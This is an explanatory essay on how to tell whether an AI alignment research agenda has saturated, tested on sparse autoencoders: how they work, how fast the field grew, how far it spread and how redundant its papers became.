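# Signs that an alignment research agenda is saturated, tested on sparse autoencoders

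## What saturation means and how sparse autoencoders work

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to find out when they don't. Most alignment researchers work within an agenda, which is a line of research with a shared method and a shared hope about what the method will achieve. An agenda is saturated when further effort on it adds little. Several agendas compete for the same limited pool of researchers at any time, so funders and students choosing a first project would like to know when one is saturated.

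Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a good test case for saturation. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite the internal state of a large AI model as a list of readable parts. The method became popular quickly from 2023. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into SAEs. Yet *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, many of them from 2025. Whether the agenda was saturated that year is debatable, and depends first on what "saturated" means.

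### Average and marginal return

A research agenda is saturated when its marginal return, the useful knowledge gained from one more unit of effort, has fallen to a low level. Someone who reads a field's literature sees its average return instead, which is everything the field has found divided by all the effort spent on it. The average return can stay high long after the marginal return has dropped.

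Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Fifty researchers work on an agenda and produce 20 useful results. Another fifty join them, and the field gains 4 more. The average over all hundred is 24/100, or 0.24 results per researcher. But the second fifty added only 4/50, or 0.08 each, against 0.40 each for the first fifty. Now suppose that a neighbouring agenda would give newcomers 0.15 results each. A funder who compares that figure with the average of 0.24 will keep hiring for the crowded agenda. The next ten people would produce about 0.8 results there and 1.5 next door. (Even 0.08 is probably generous, since it is itself an average over fifty people, and the hundredth may have added less than the fifty-first.)

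There is no fixed threshold for a "low" marginal return. The sensible comparison is with what the same people would find elsewhere, so an agenda can become saturated because other agendas became more productive. A saturated agenda can also recover, because a cheaper tool or a new kind of data may make new results possible. Earlier work on an agenda may have been productive even if the marginal return is now low, as it was for the first fifty researchers in the example.

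### Three states that look like saturation

An agenda can stop producing results and lose researchers for reasons other than saturation, such as its central hypothesis being false. In that case, early researchers didn't use up the easy results. The hundredth researcher is no worse placed than the first was, because neither could have got the results they hoped for.

Anthropic's interpretability team ran into a case of this. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs one number, and in language models a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The team hoped to train models without this problem by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons still responded to mixtures even in models with a single active neuron. The team then explained this with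 a small calculation involving four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own characteristic word, and one neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for only the first kind, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, so the average prediction loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favors the lower loss, and therefore the mixed neuron. More researchers would not have changed this result, and the team abandoned the approach as non-viable, though showing why it failed was arguably the most useful thing to come out of it.

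An agenda can also become saturated because researchers have answered its question. Before 2022, nobody had clearly shown that a neural network will store more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained on artificial data. Because that demonstration worked, a second one on the same kind of network would have added little. The open questions were now whether large models do the same and how to separate the stored concepts.

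An agenda can also saturate because a better method takes over its question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's groups, describes how this happened to principal component analysis and related methods. These methods find the main directions in a dataset, and researchers widely used them to break a network's internal state into parts. They can never find more directions than the data has dimensions. Once researchers believed that models store more concepts than that, they turned to methods without this limit, including SAEs. A month of work with principal components may yield as much as it ever did, but the same month now yields more with another method.

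The right response depends on which state an agenda is in. If it is saturated, the core team can continue while newcomers work on something else. If its hypothesis is false, the core team should stop too. If its question has been answered, people are needed to apply the answer. If its method has been replaced, the question remains open and the staff need to retrain. An agenda can be in more than one of these states at once, or appear to be. Sharkey and his co-authors left open whether the hypothesis behind SAEs is fundamentally valid or only useful in practice, and thought that better methods might exist if it is only useful. So if SAE research began to yield less, there would be at least three possible explanations.

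### Why the return has to be read from signs

Nobody can observe the marginal return directly, because it is the difference between what happens with the extra researcher and what happens without them, and only one of these takes place. Even the results that do appear can't simply be counted as useful or not, because their usefulness depends on what other people later do with them.

Progress is also hard to measure in interpretability, the part of alignment research that studies what goes on inside models. In most of machine learning, a team can use a number such as the error on unseen data to see whether last month's work helped. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" searching for an equivalent for SAEs, found nothing satisfactory, and said they were to some extent wandering in the dark. If a team can't be sure how good its latest dictionary is, it has little hope of knowing what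 the next ten researchers would add.

A sign of saturation is an observation that is more likely if an agenda is saturated than if it is not. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is, so something equally common in healthy agendas is not evidence of saturation. Anyone who follows a field can look for four signs: many new entrants, papers that repeat one another, negative results that agree, and leading teams that move their effort elsewhere. All four can have innocent explanations. Researchers may join because the work is going well, repeated papers may be replications that the field badly needed, negative results may agree because they share a flawed set-up, and teams may change course for unrelated reasons.

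### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied small models including Pythia-70M, in which the activation passed from one layer to the next has 512 numbers. The activation encodes what the model has computed about the text so far, but nobody designed this encoding, and people can't read it directly from the numbers.

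Most neurons respond to more than one concept. "Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition: the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. A feature here means a concept that the model itself represents. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for far more that are nearly so. A model can therefore give each feature a direction of its own and put up with some overlap. The price is interference, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others. If each feature is rare, two overlapping ones are seldom active together and the price stays small. Elhage and colleagues saw this in a network that had to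 squeeze five features into two numbers. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it packed in more of them at an angle to one another. (Later work has challenged parts of this picture for real models.)

If superposition holds, an activation is a sum of a few features, each multiplied by a strength. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), a beginner's guide by the blogger Robert_AIZI, gives an example in which a model might output "prince" because its activation was 2 times a royal feature plus 0.5 times a male feature plus 3 times a young feature. The researcher sees only the total, so the SAE has to find both the feature directions and their strengths.

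It does so with a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the activation has numbers. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

In words: multiply the numbers in the activation by a set of learned weights, add them up, add a learned constant, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. ReLU is the name of that last step, and it allows a latent to be fully off. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds everything up, together with a constant b, to get a rewritten activation x̂:

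x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Interpretability papers often also call latents "features". Sharkey and colleagues point out that "feature" already has several meanings, and it helps to keep the two terms separate because a latent may not capture anything the model uses.

Nobody fills in the dictionary by hand. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions together to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a very large number of activations:

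L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is zero if the SAE reproduces the activation perfectly. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, a dictionary this large could reproduce the activation through countless arbitrary mixtures of latents, which would be as unreadable as the original. If λ is too high, the SAE reduces the penalty by leaving out information, and in the extreme case no latent fires at all.

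A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let the activation be (1.2, 1.6), and let the dictionary hold three directions: the horizontal axis (1, 0), the vertical axis (0, 1) and a slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). The slanted direction alone rebuilds the activation at strength 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The two axes also rebuild it, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both reconstructions have zero error, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths. That sum is 2 for the slanted direction and 2.8 for the axes. At λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.20 and 0.28, so training favours the code with one active latent.

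The comparison is fair only because all three directions have length 1. If the SAE could stretch the slanted direction to (6, 8), a strength of 0.2 would give the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Even with that rule, the penalty makes SAEs of this kind systematically underestimate strengths. At λ = 0.1, the best strength for the slanted direction is 1.95 instead of 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error it causes. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents some later SAE variants as fixes for this underestimation.

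Suppose the model in this example really has two separate features, one along each axis, and they happened to be active together. The SAE will still represent them with the single slanted latent if the mixture is common enough in the training data to be worth including in the dictionary. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the latents match the model's features, which is much of the reason the loss can't serve as the missing measure of success.

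Bricken's team knew of stronger algorithms for finding dictionaries but chose the SAE partly because it is weak. A stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder does roughly the same computation as a layer of the model, so the model could plausibly extract any features the SAE finds.

### Probes, steering and baselines

Before SAEs, researchers already used linear probes to study what activations contain. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects examples of harmful and harmless requests, records the model's activations on each, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activations while it runs in order to change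 its behaviour. An SAE latent can supply that direction, but researchers can also get one without an SAE by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another.

Probes and subtracted averages are the natural baselines for SAEs, meaning the simpler methods that SAEs must beat to show their worth. Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that when the target is known in advance, researchers should compare a classifier built on SAE latents with a probe on the original activations that is given the same information. They suggest directions taken directly from the activations as the baseline for controlling a model's behaviour.

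The case for SAEs rests largely on their ability to find concepts that researchers haven't specified in advance. A probe needs a labelled dataset for each property, while an SAE takes a lot of compute to train once and then provides a whole dictionary of concepts, including ones nobody thought to look for. If a model represents a lie in some unexpected way, a researcher can't write the training set for a probe that detects it. So if probes beat SAEs on a familiar task, such as spotting harmful requests, that counts against using SAEs for that task but much less against using them for discovery. Defenders of SAEs also need to show that SAEs have led to discoveries.

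### What the agenda hoped for

The strongest hope for sparse autoencoders predates them. Elhage's team wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive people. Testing can't provide this, because there are always untested situations. A complete list of the model's features might, because it would let researchers make claims about everything in the model. The team had in mind the claim that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits, which are chains of features that carry out particular computations. They did not expect those features to be missing from the model, because a model that represents the world has to represent lying.

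Completeness is the hardest part of this. A list of most of a model's concepts is useful for many things, but it can't support a claim that something happens nowhere in the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The model could name every London borough, but their largest SAE, with about 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them. They thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features, and that finding them all with existing methods would take more computation than training the model had.

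*Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's announcement of the October 2023 results, described a more modest hope of eventually being able to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside". That requires finding the relevant features, but not all of them. Which hope we measure progress against affects any judgement about saturation, since work that brings a complete list of features no closer may still find useful latents.

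### From toy data to commercial models

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published the agenda's first milestone, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from known directions, twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an SAE on the activations without giving it the directions. To their slight surprise, the learned directions closely matched the true ones. The match held across an almost tenfold range of penalty values and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. Results on a small real language model were less clear, and they published early so that others could build on the toy result. At the end of 2022, the agenda's only success was therefore on artificial data. Other researchers reproduced that result the following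 June in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023), and described the original method as struggling on real models.

Two papers changed that in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham's group trained SAEs on two small language models and compared the latents with several baselines, including principal components and random directions. To score each one, they had a language model read texts on which it was active, write a description, and use that description to predict its activity on other texts. The SAE latents scored far higher than the baselines in the early layers, but the advantage shrank deeper in the model and almost disappeared in the last layer. The individual scores were also modest. The first five latents in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

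In October, Bricken's team at Anthropic published a much more detailed study of a deliberately tiny one-layer model. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from its 512 neurons and mostly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which was which found the latents much more interpretable than the neurons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core result on another one-layer model. Anthropic now judged that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". This was in effect a forecast of high marginal returns, because it implied that the method worked and that more effort would extend it to large models.

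Scaling work in 2024 confirmed part of the forecast. In May, Templeton and colleagues reported three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Others related to deception, power-seeking and flattery, but the team warned against reading much into this, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. In a test on ten million tokens, 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired, compared with 35% in the middle one, so a dictionary eight times the size gave only a little over four times as many working latents.

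OpenAI followed in June with an SAE of 16 million latents for GPT-4, and in July Google DeepMind gave early access to SAEs for its open model Gemma 2, according to the dates in LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of forum posts on the subject. When OpenAI's researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the reconstruction error meant that the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Still, in January 2025 Sharkey's review called sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, the most popular approach of its kind in the field, while also listing about eight of its limitations.

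## How many people enter an agenda, and from how far away

Crowding is the easiest sign of saturation to notice, but people also join an agenda because it is going well, so the number of people means little unless we know why they joined. Where they came from also matters, because an agenda that attracts only its founders' students and friends is in a different position from one that strangers have taken up.

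### Counting people and papers

Marginal return is measured per unit of effort, so the ideal count would be of working time. The closest figure for interpretability is an estimate in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team. In April 2024 the team thought there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks and uses SAEs as one method. Seventeen of those positions, about a third, were on the team itself, which had hired ten people during 2023.

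This was a rough guess in a recruitment notice, and it doesn't separate SAEs from other interpretability work. Even at Anthropic, dictionary learning was one of three main interpretability groups, alongside attention and circuits.

Counting only full-time posts also leaves out many trainees. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has mentored about 50 alumni of MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, according to its page *Neel Nanda*. That is as many people as Anthropic estimated were in the whole field in 2024, though it is unknown how many of the alumni worked on SAEs or stayed in research. In December 2025, over 600 people attended a mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin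 Moreno's proposal for the next edition. Comparing that attendance with Anthropic's estimate would overstate the field's growth, because attending a workshop takes only a day and the estimate counted full-time posts.

Papers are easier to count, but the count depends heavily on where one looks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched three databases. Many relevant papers never use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and much of the early work is on blogs and forums that the databases don't cover. Many irrelevant papers also talk about mechanisms, and most of the results from the medical database PubMed concerned mechanistic explanations in medicine. Web of Science gave accurate but sparse results: 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024.

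*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) instead classifies the papers accepted at five large AI conferences by topic, and counts 27 on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. But the field's first academic workshop, held at the ICML conference that year, received 143 submissions, according to its later organisers in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). Three reasonable measures of the field's output in 2024 therefore give 23, 27 and 143.

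None of these isolates SAEs either, but the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues does. Of its 138 studies, 1 is from 2023, 18 are from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to the cutoff of 12 October.

| What is counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability papers in Web of Science (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | 9 | 23 | – | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability papers accepted at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | 13 | 27 | 100 | – |
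| Submissions to the mechanistic interpretability workshop (Arditi and colleagues) | – | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| SAE studies included in one survey (Lamsiyah and colleagues) | 1 | 18 | 53 | 66 (to 12 October) |

Lamsiyah's team warns against reading the last row as a growth curve. They concentrated on publications from 2024 onwards, mostly at language and machine learning venues, and kept 138 of 194 candidates. They also dated each study by the version they cite, so they list Cunningham's September 2023 paper under 2024 and OpenAI's June 2024 paper on GPT-4 under 2025. The row does support the weaker claim that researchers were still publishing on SAEs in some quantity a year and a half after Google DeepMind's announcement.

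### Growth against the wider field

All of AI research was growing in these years, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 12,121 papers in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025, which is 1.6 times as many. If mechanistic interpretability had only kept its share, its 13 papers would have become 21. It had 100, and its share rose from about 0.11% to 0.51%. The growth of AI research therefore explains only a small part of the rise. (The calculation can't be repeated for SAEs with the survey's figures, because nobody knows what fraction of SAE papers the survey picked up each year.)

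The choice of period matters as well. Workshop submissions rose from 143 to 320 over about seventeen months, then from 320 to 801 in seven. Assuming steady growth within each interval, submissions doubled every fifteen months in the first and every five months in the second. Anyone who compared only the first and last editions would miss this acceleration and might miss its causes.

These counts also lag behind people's choice of project. *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024) called the first workshop, which it announced, a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. Someone who chose an SAE project in January 2025 might finish it that summer and appear in conference proceedings in 2026. Work on many of the SAE papers published after Google DeepMind's announcement must have begun before it, so counting them doesn't show how many newcomers still chose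 SAEs afterwards.

People disagree about what fast growth means. Khanbayov and Kurban treat it as a reason to join. They suggest that researchers choose topics that are new, already present at several conferences, and have recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year. They tested a version of this rule on 223 topics as of 2022. Of the 71 topics it selected, 19 (27%) had at least tripled their yearly papers by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all the topics, so fast growth did predict more growth. The other 52 were false alarms, including federated learning and contrastive learning, which had grown quickly and then levelled off.

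Mechanistic interpretability met the criteria of Khanbayov and Kurban's test in 2025, and they think it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. A student worried about saturation might see that forecast and stay away. The test can't show whether that would be the right choice, because it predicts the number of papers and not what each one adds.

### When entry becomes cheap

The biggest problem with treating crowding as a sign of saturation is that the difficulty of entering an agenda changes. When entry gets easier, more people enter, regardless of whether further work has become more or less productive.

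SAE research became much easier to enter in 2024, when Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs trained on Gemma 2. Making it took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. DeepMind also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, enough to fill some 22,500 one-terabyte drives.

Training the dictionaries would cost roughly $210,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices of $1.20 to $2.00 per chip-hour. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². If a specialised AI chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the work takes 6.3 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, or about 175,000 chip-hours. The estimate excludes the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations, storing them, and paying staff. After the release, a student could download the dictionaries for free and start a project the same day.

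AI tools then reduced the work in the rest of a project. By 2026 a coding agent could run experiments and write them up as something that looked like a conference paper. Arditi and colleagues saw the effects at their workshop. About 9% of submissions had a single author in 2024, and 24% did in 2026. The share from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. When they ran every submission through a commercial AI-text detector, both kinds of submission were rated as more AI-generated than average.

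Solo papers can't account for the whole increase, because submissions without them still rose from about 130 to about 610, or 4.7-fold instead of 5.6-fold. The organisers thought much of the growth came from the natural expansion of the research community, and didn't try to separate this from the effect of the tools. Still, the average submission in 2026 probably took less human work than the average one in 2024. It may also have a weaker result, since papers that read as heavily AI-generated were accepted much less often. Over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

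An agenda that is easy to enter can still have high returns. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a first SAE project used to take twelve months, including nine to train a dictionary, and takes three with a downloaded dictionary. Suppose also that the agenda is so crowded that the typical project is half as useful as before. The return per month has doubled, from 1/12 to 0.5/3, or 1/6. Readers would find the new papers disappointing compared with the old ones, but a funder would still be right to pay for more of them.

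But the funder's calculation should also include other people's time. An author can now produce a weak paper very quickly, but reviewers still have to read it. The workshop's organisers often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review because the abstracts were incomprehensible or the references were fabricated. If most of the effort in an agenda shifts from writing papers to checking them, counting authors won't reveal the change.

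One way around the problem is to count only entrants who give up something substantial, such as researchers who leave a job for a full-time interpretability post or labs that train their own dictionaries. They have more reason than a student with a free weekend to ask what the work is likely to produce. By this standard, Anthropic's ten hires in 2023 are better evidence of high expected returns than several hundred workshop submissions in 2026, although a well-funded company can also be wrong about returns.

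### A measure of distance

Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, proposed looking at who builds on a line of research as well as how many people do. If only the discoverers' collaborators build on a finding, it may depend on assumptions, methods or materials that the group shares. Researchers outside the group find out whether it holds elsewhere when they build on it.

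They illustrate this with two medical papers. In 2002, a group led by Piero Anversa reported evidence of stem cells in the heart that might repair it after a heart attack. Citations rose sharply for five years, but came mostly from teams and topics close to the original paper. Anversa was also well placed to promote the idea, since he sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals, reviewed hundreds of papers for one of them, and served on panels that awarded US government grants. Outside researchers could not replicate the early findings. Journals eventually retracted more than 30 related papers amid claims of fabricated data, and citations fell sharply.

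The other paper, published in 2000 by a team that included Tasuku Honjo, was about blocking the signals that hold back the immune system. It gained attention much more slowly, but from increasingly distant groups and topics. Cancer immunotherapy grew out of this research, and Honjo shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2018. In the first few years, a citation count would have ranked the less important paper higher.

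Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence, especially when one involves alleged fraud. The team therefore built a diffusion index to measure how far a subfield's influence has spread, and applied it across biomedicine.

To do this, they gave each paper a position in two abstract spaces, each position being a list of 100 numbers. They used an algorithm designed for text, which places documents close together if they contain similar words. For the social space, they replaced the words with the paper's authors, so that papers from the same network of collaborators are close together. For the scientific space, they used the paper's standard medical subject headings, so that work on similar diseases and tissues is close together.

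To define the subfields, they started from 28,504 papers by eminent biomedical scientists and used PubMed's tool for finding similar articles to gather a small literature around each one. Together these contained nearly 1.9 million papers, with more than 80 million citations. For each subfield and year, they took the papers that cited the subfield in that year or the previous one and averaged the distance from each citing paper to the work it cited. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two positions, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

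A toy version with two dimensions instead of 100 shows how the index behaves. Suppose a subfield's work is at (1, 0) in the social space, and three papers cite it, at (0.96, 0.28), (0.96, −0.28) and (0.8, 0.6). All these positions have length 1, so each paper's cosine with the subfield is its first coordinate, and its distance is 1 minus that. The distances are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.2, and the index is their average, about 0.09. A second subfield is also at (1, 0), but the papers that cite it are at (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Its distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so its index is about 0.53. Both subfields have three citations, but the second subfield's come from people much further away.

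If the first subfield gains 300 more citations, split equally among the same three positions, its index stays at 0.09, so friends can inflate a citation count without changing the index. If it instead gains only one citation, from a stranger at (0, 1), the index rises to (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.32.

The team wanted to predict collapses of attention. For every year, they calculated the change in a subfield's citations from two years earlier and compared it with the subfield's usual ups and downs. They counted a drop as a collapse if it was among the most extreme 0.5% of all these changes and the subfield kept losing attention afterwards. By the end of 2019, 4,480 of the 28,504 subfields (about 16%) had collapsed.

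Low diffusion in one year predicted collapse in the next, after controlling for factors including a subfield's age, size, growth, citations and retractions. Diffusion was measured relative to other subfields of the same age. In the social space, a decrease of one standard deviation in diffusion raised the log odds of collapse by 0.277. A subfield one standard deviation below the average therefore had e^(2 × 0.277), or 1.74, times the odds of collapse of a subfield one standard deviation above it. This is Kang and colleagues' headline result of 74% higher odds (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). The same calculation for the scientific space, where the coefficient is 0.204, gives about 50% higher odds.

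It makes sense that social distance mattered more. A finding can be sound and still stay within its topic, just as a breast cancer treatment can work without being relevant to heart disease. It is more worrying if other teams working on the same topic don't take the finding up. Subfields were also more likely to collapse if star scientists had written a large share of their papers.

But the 74% figure is less useful for deciding what to fund than it sounds, because collapses are rare. The data contain about 1.3 million yearly observations and 4,480 collapses, so a subfield's average chance of collapsing in a given year is around 0.34%. With odds 74% higher for closed subfields, that average implies a chance of roughly 0.45% for a closed subfield and 0.26% for an open one. A funder who withdrew from every closed subfield would nearly always be leaving one that was not about to collapse. Kang's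 team also points out that a small, dense network may be what a risky project needs at the start.

### How far SAEs spread

Computing the index for SAEs would require a map of AI research like the one Kang's team made for biomedicine, but some of the pattern is visible without one.

The agenda began among people who knew each other's work well. Lee Sharkey co-wrote both the Conjecture report and the paper by Cunningham's group. Hoagy Cunningham was writing for Anthropic's updates by April 2024 and co-wrote the Claude 3 Sonnet study that May. Nanda, who had repeated Anthropic's one-layer result, became central to the agenda. He is an author of six of the 19 works that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite and date to 2024.

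The wider community was fairly closed too. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic interpretability developed on blogs and forums, separately from the academics who were already interpreting language models, and some of those academics later complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes a post in which Nanda was glad the field was "growing outside of the EA bubble". EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI safety.

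This is roughly what a subfield with low social diffusion looks like, and in 2024 it was getting a great deal of attention. By August of that year there were already complaints within interpretability that researchers had converged on SAEs too early, with no record of practical successes to justify neglecting other methods. Kang's results would have put the agenda among those at higher risk of a collapse of attention. (They would have said the same about many young agendas that went on to do well.)

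The later papers come from further away. Lamsiyah's team cites roughly 60 works dated 2026, and none lists Nanda among its named authors. This is a crude measure, and it must partly reflect the change of direction by Nanda's own team. Their survey has 1 study of speech, images or other non-text data from 2025 and 11 from 2026, while studies mainly about dictionary design went from 12 to 10. Researchers have used SAEs to assign medical billing codes, analyse speech recognition systems and measure how similar companies are. Most of the people doing these projects were not Anthropic's or Nanda's collaborators, though the projects may or may not have gained much from SAEs.

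This spread deserves less weight than it would in biomedicine, because free dictionaries let distant groups try SAEs easily. A team that downloads a dictionary and uses it for a month has committed little to the method.

Even a collapse of attention would not show whether the agenda was saturated. Kang's index predicts a fall in citations, but citations can fall because researchers move to newer topics while the old work still yields results. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reports meeting people who say SAEs don't work, and calls this view an overcorrection.

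Funding also shifts more slowly than attention. In more than 80% of the collapsed biomedical subfields, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse, and the median subfield had six such grants by the end of 2019. Kang and colleagues think funders were slow to react, though some of the grants may have gone to work that was still productive. Researchers who arrived late, publishing in a subfield around the time of its collapse, produced fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier, although the late arrivals may have been less established to begin with.

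## Repeated papers and gains on internal metrics

Crowding does little harm if newcomers keep finding new things. If they mostly repeat one another, that is a more direct sign of saturation than crowding, because it reflects what the extra effort produced and not just how much there was.

A paper is redundant when its result was already available, or when it changes no later decision, such as which method other researchers choose. Training an SAE on one more language model may produce new numbers without changing what anyone does. Replications are harder to classify because the original result was already available, but nobody knew whether other researchers would get the same result, and finding out can change many decisions.

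### Measuring redundancy

The easiest measure to compute is text similarity. An analyst turns each abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and measures the distance from each new paper to the closest earlier one. If that distance shrinks year by year, papers are becoming more alike. But this measures wording, and papers on SAEs share much of their vocabulary whatever they find. It also misses repeats in different words. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two new SAE designs in 2024, called Gated and JumpReLU. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that in one common form the two are mathematically equivalent, although they are trained differently. Comparing the abstracts probably wouldn't reveal that.

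An analyst can also count how often two teams independently reach the same result at almost the same time. In December 2024, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda announced a design called the Matryoshka SAE in a forum post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Noa Nabeshima had published the same idea under the same name a week earlier. The field would have had the idea without Bussmann's team, so their post added little as a discovery. Coincidences like this suggest there were more capable people than obvious next steps. But they are weak evidence of saturation, because young agendas full of easy results also have many obvious next steps.

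A third measure is the share of papers that propose a new variant of the method and score it on the same metric as the previous variant. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) list ten proposed improvements to the original SAE, all from 2024, and say that most of them targeted the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Such work may have become less common since. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the share of studies mainly about dictionary design fell from 23% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, but the survey selected studies too unevenly to prove a trend.

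The most informative measure is the gain per variant, or how much each new design improves on the best earlier one. Gains that shrink towards zero are nearly direct evidence of diminishing marginal returns, provided that the metric tracks something worth having.

### Estimating what is left to find

Repeats also become more common as fewer results are left to discover, and the overlap between two teams' results gives an estimate of how many are left. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what fraction of a second catch is marked.

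Suppose (with invented numbers) that two teams each list the limitations of SAEs. The first team lists 20 and the second lists 15, and 12 limitations appear on both lists. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80%. If it found the same share of all limitations, its 20 are 80% of the total, so the total is about 25:

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 limitations, which is 92% of 25. A third team could expect to add at most two.

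This only works if the teams search independently, and researchers in the same agenda rarely do. Suppose that 11 of the 12 shared limitations come from a review that both teams had read. Without those, the first team found 9 limitations and the second found 4, with 1 in common. The same formula now gives 9 × 4 / 1 = 36 limitations outside the review, or 47 in total. The teams have found 23 of 47, which is 49%. (An estimate that rests on a single shared item is very rough, but it shows how far the first answer could be off.)

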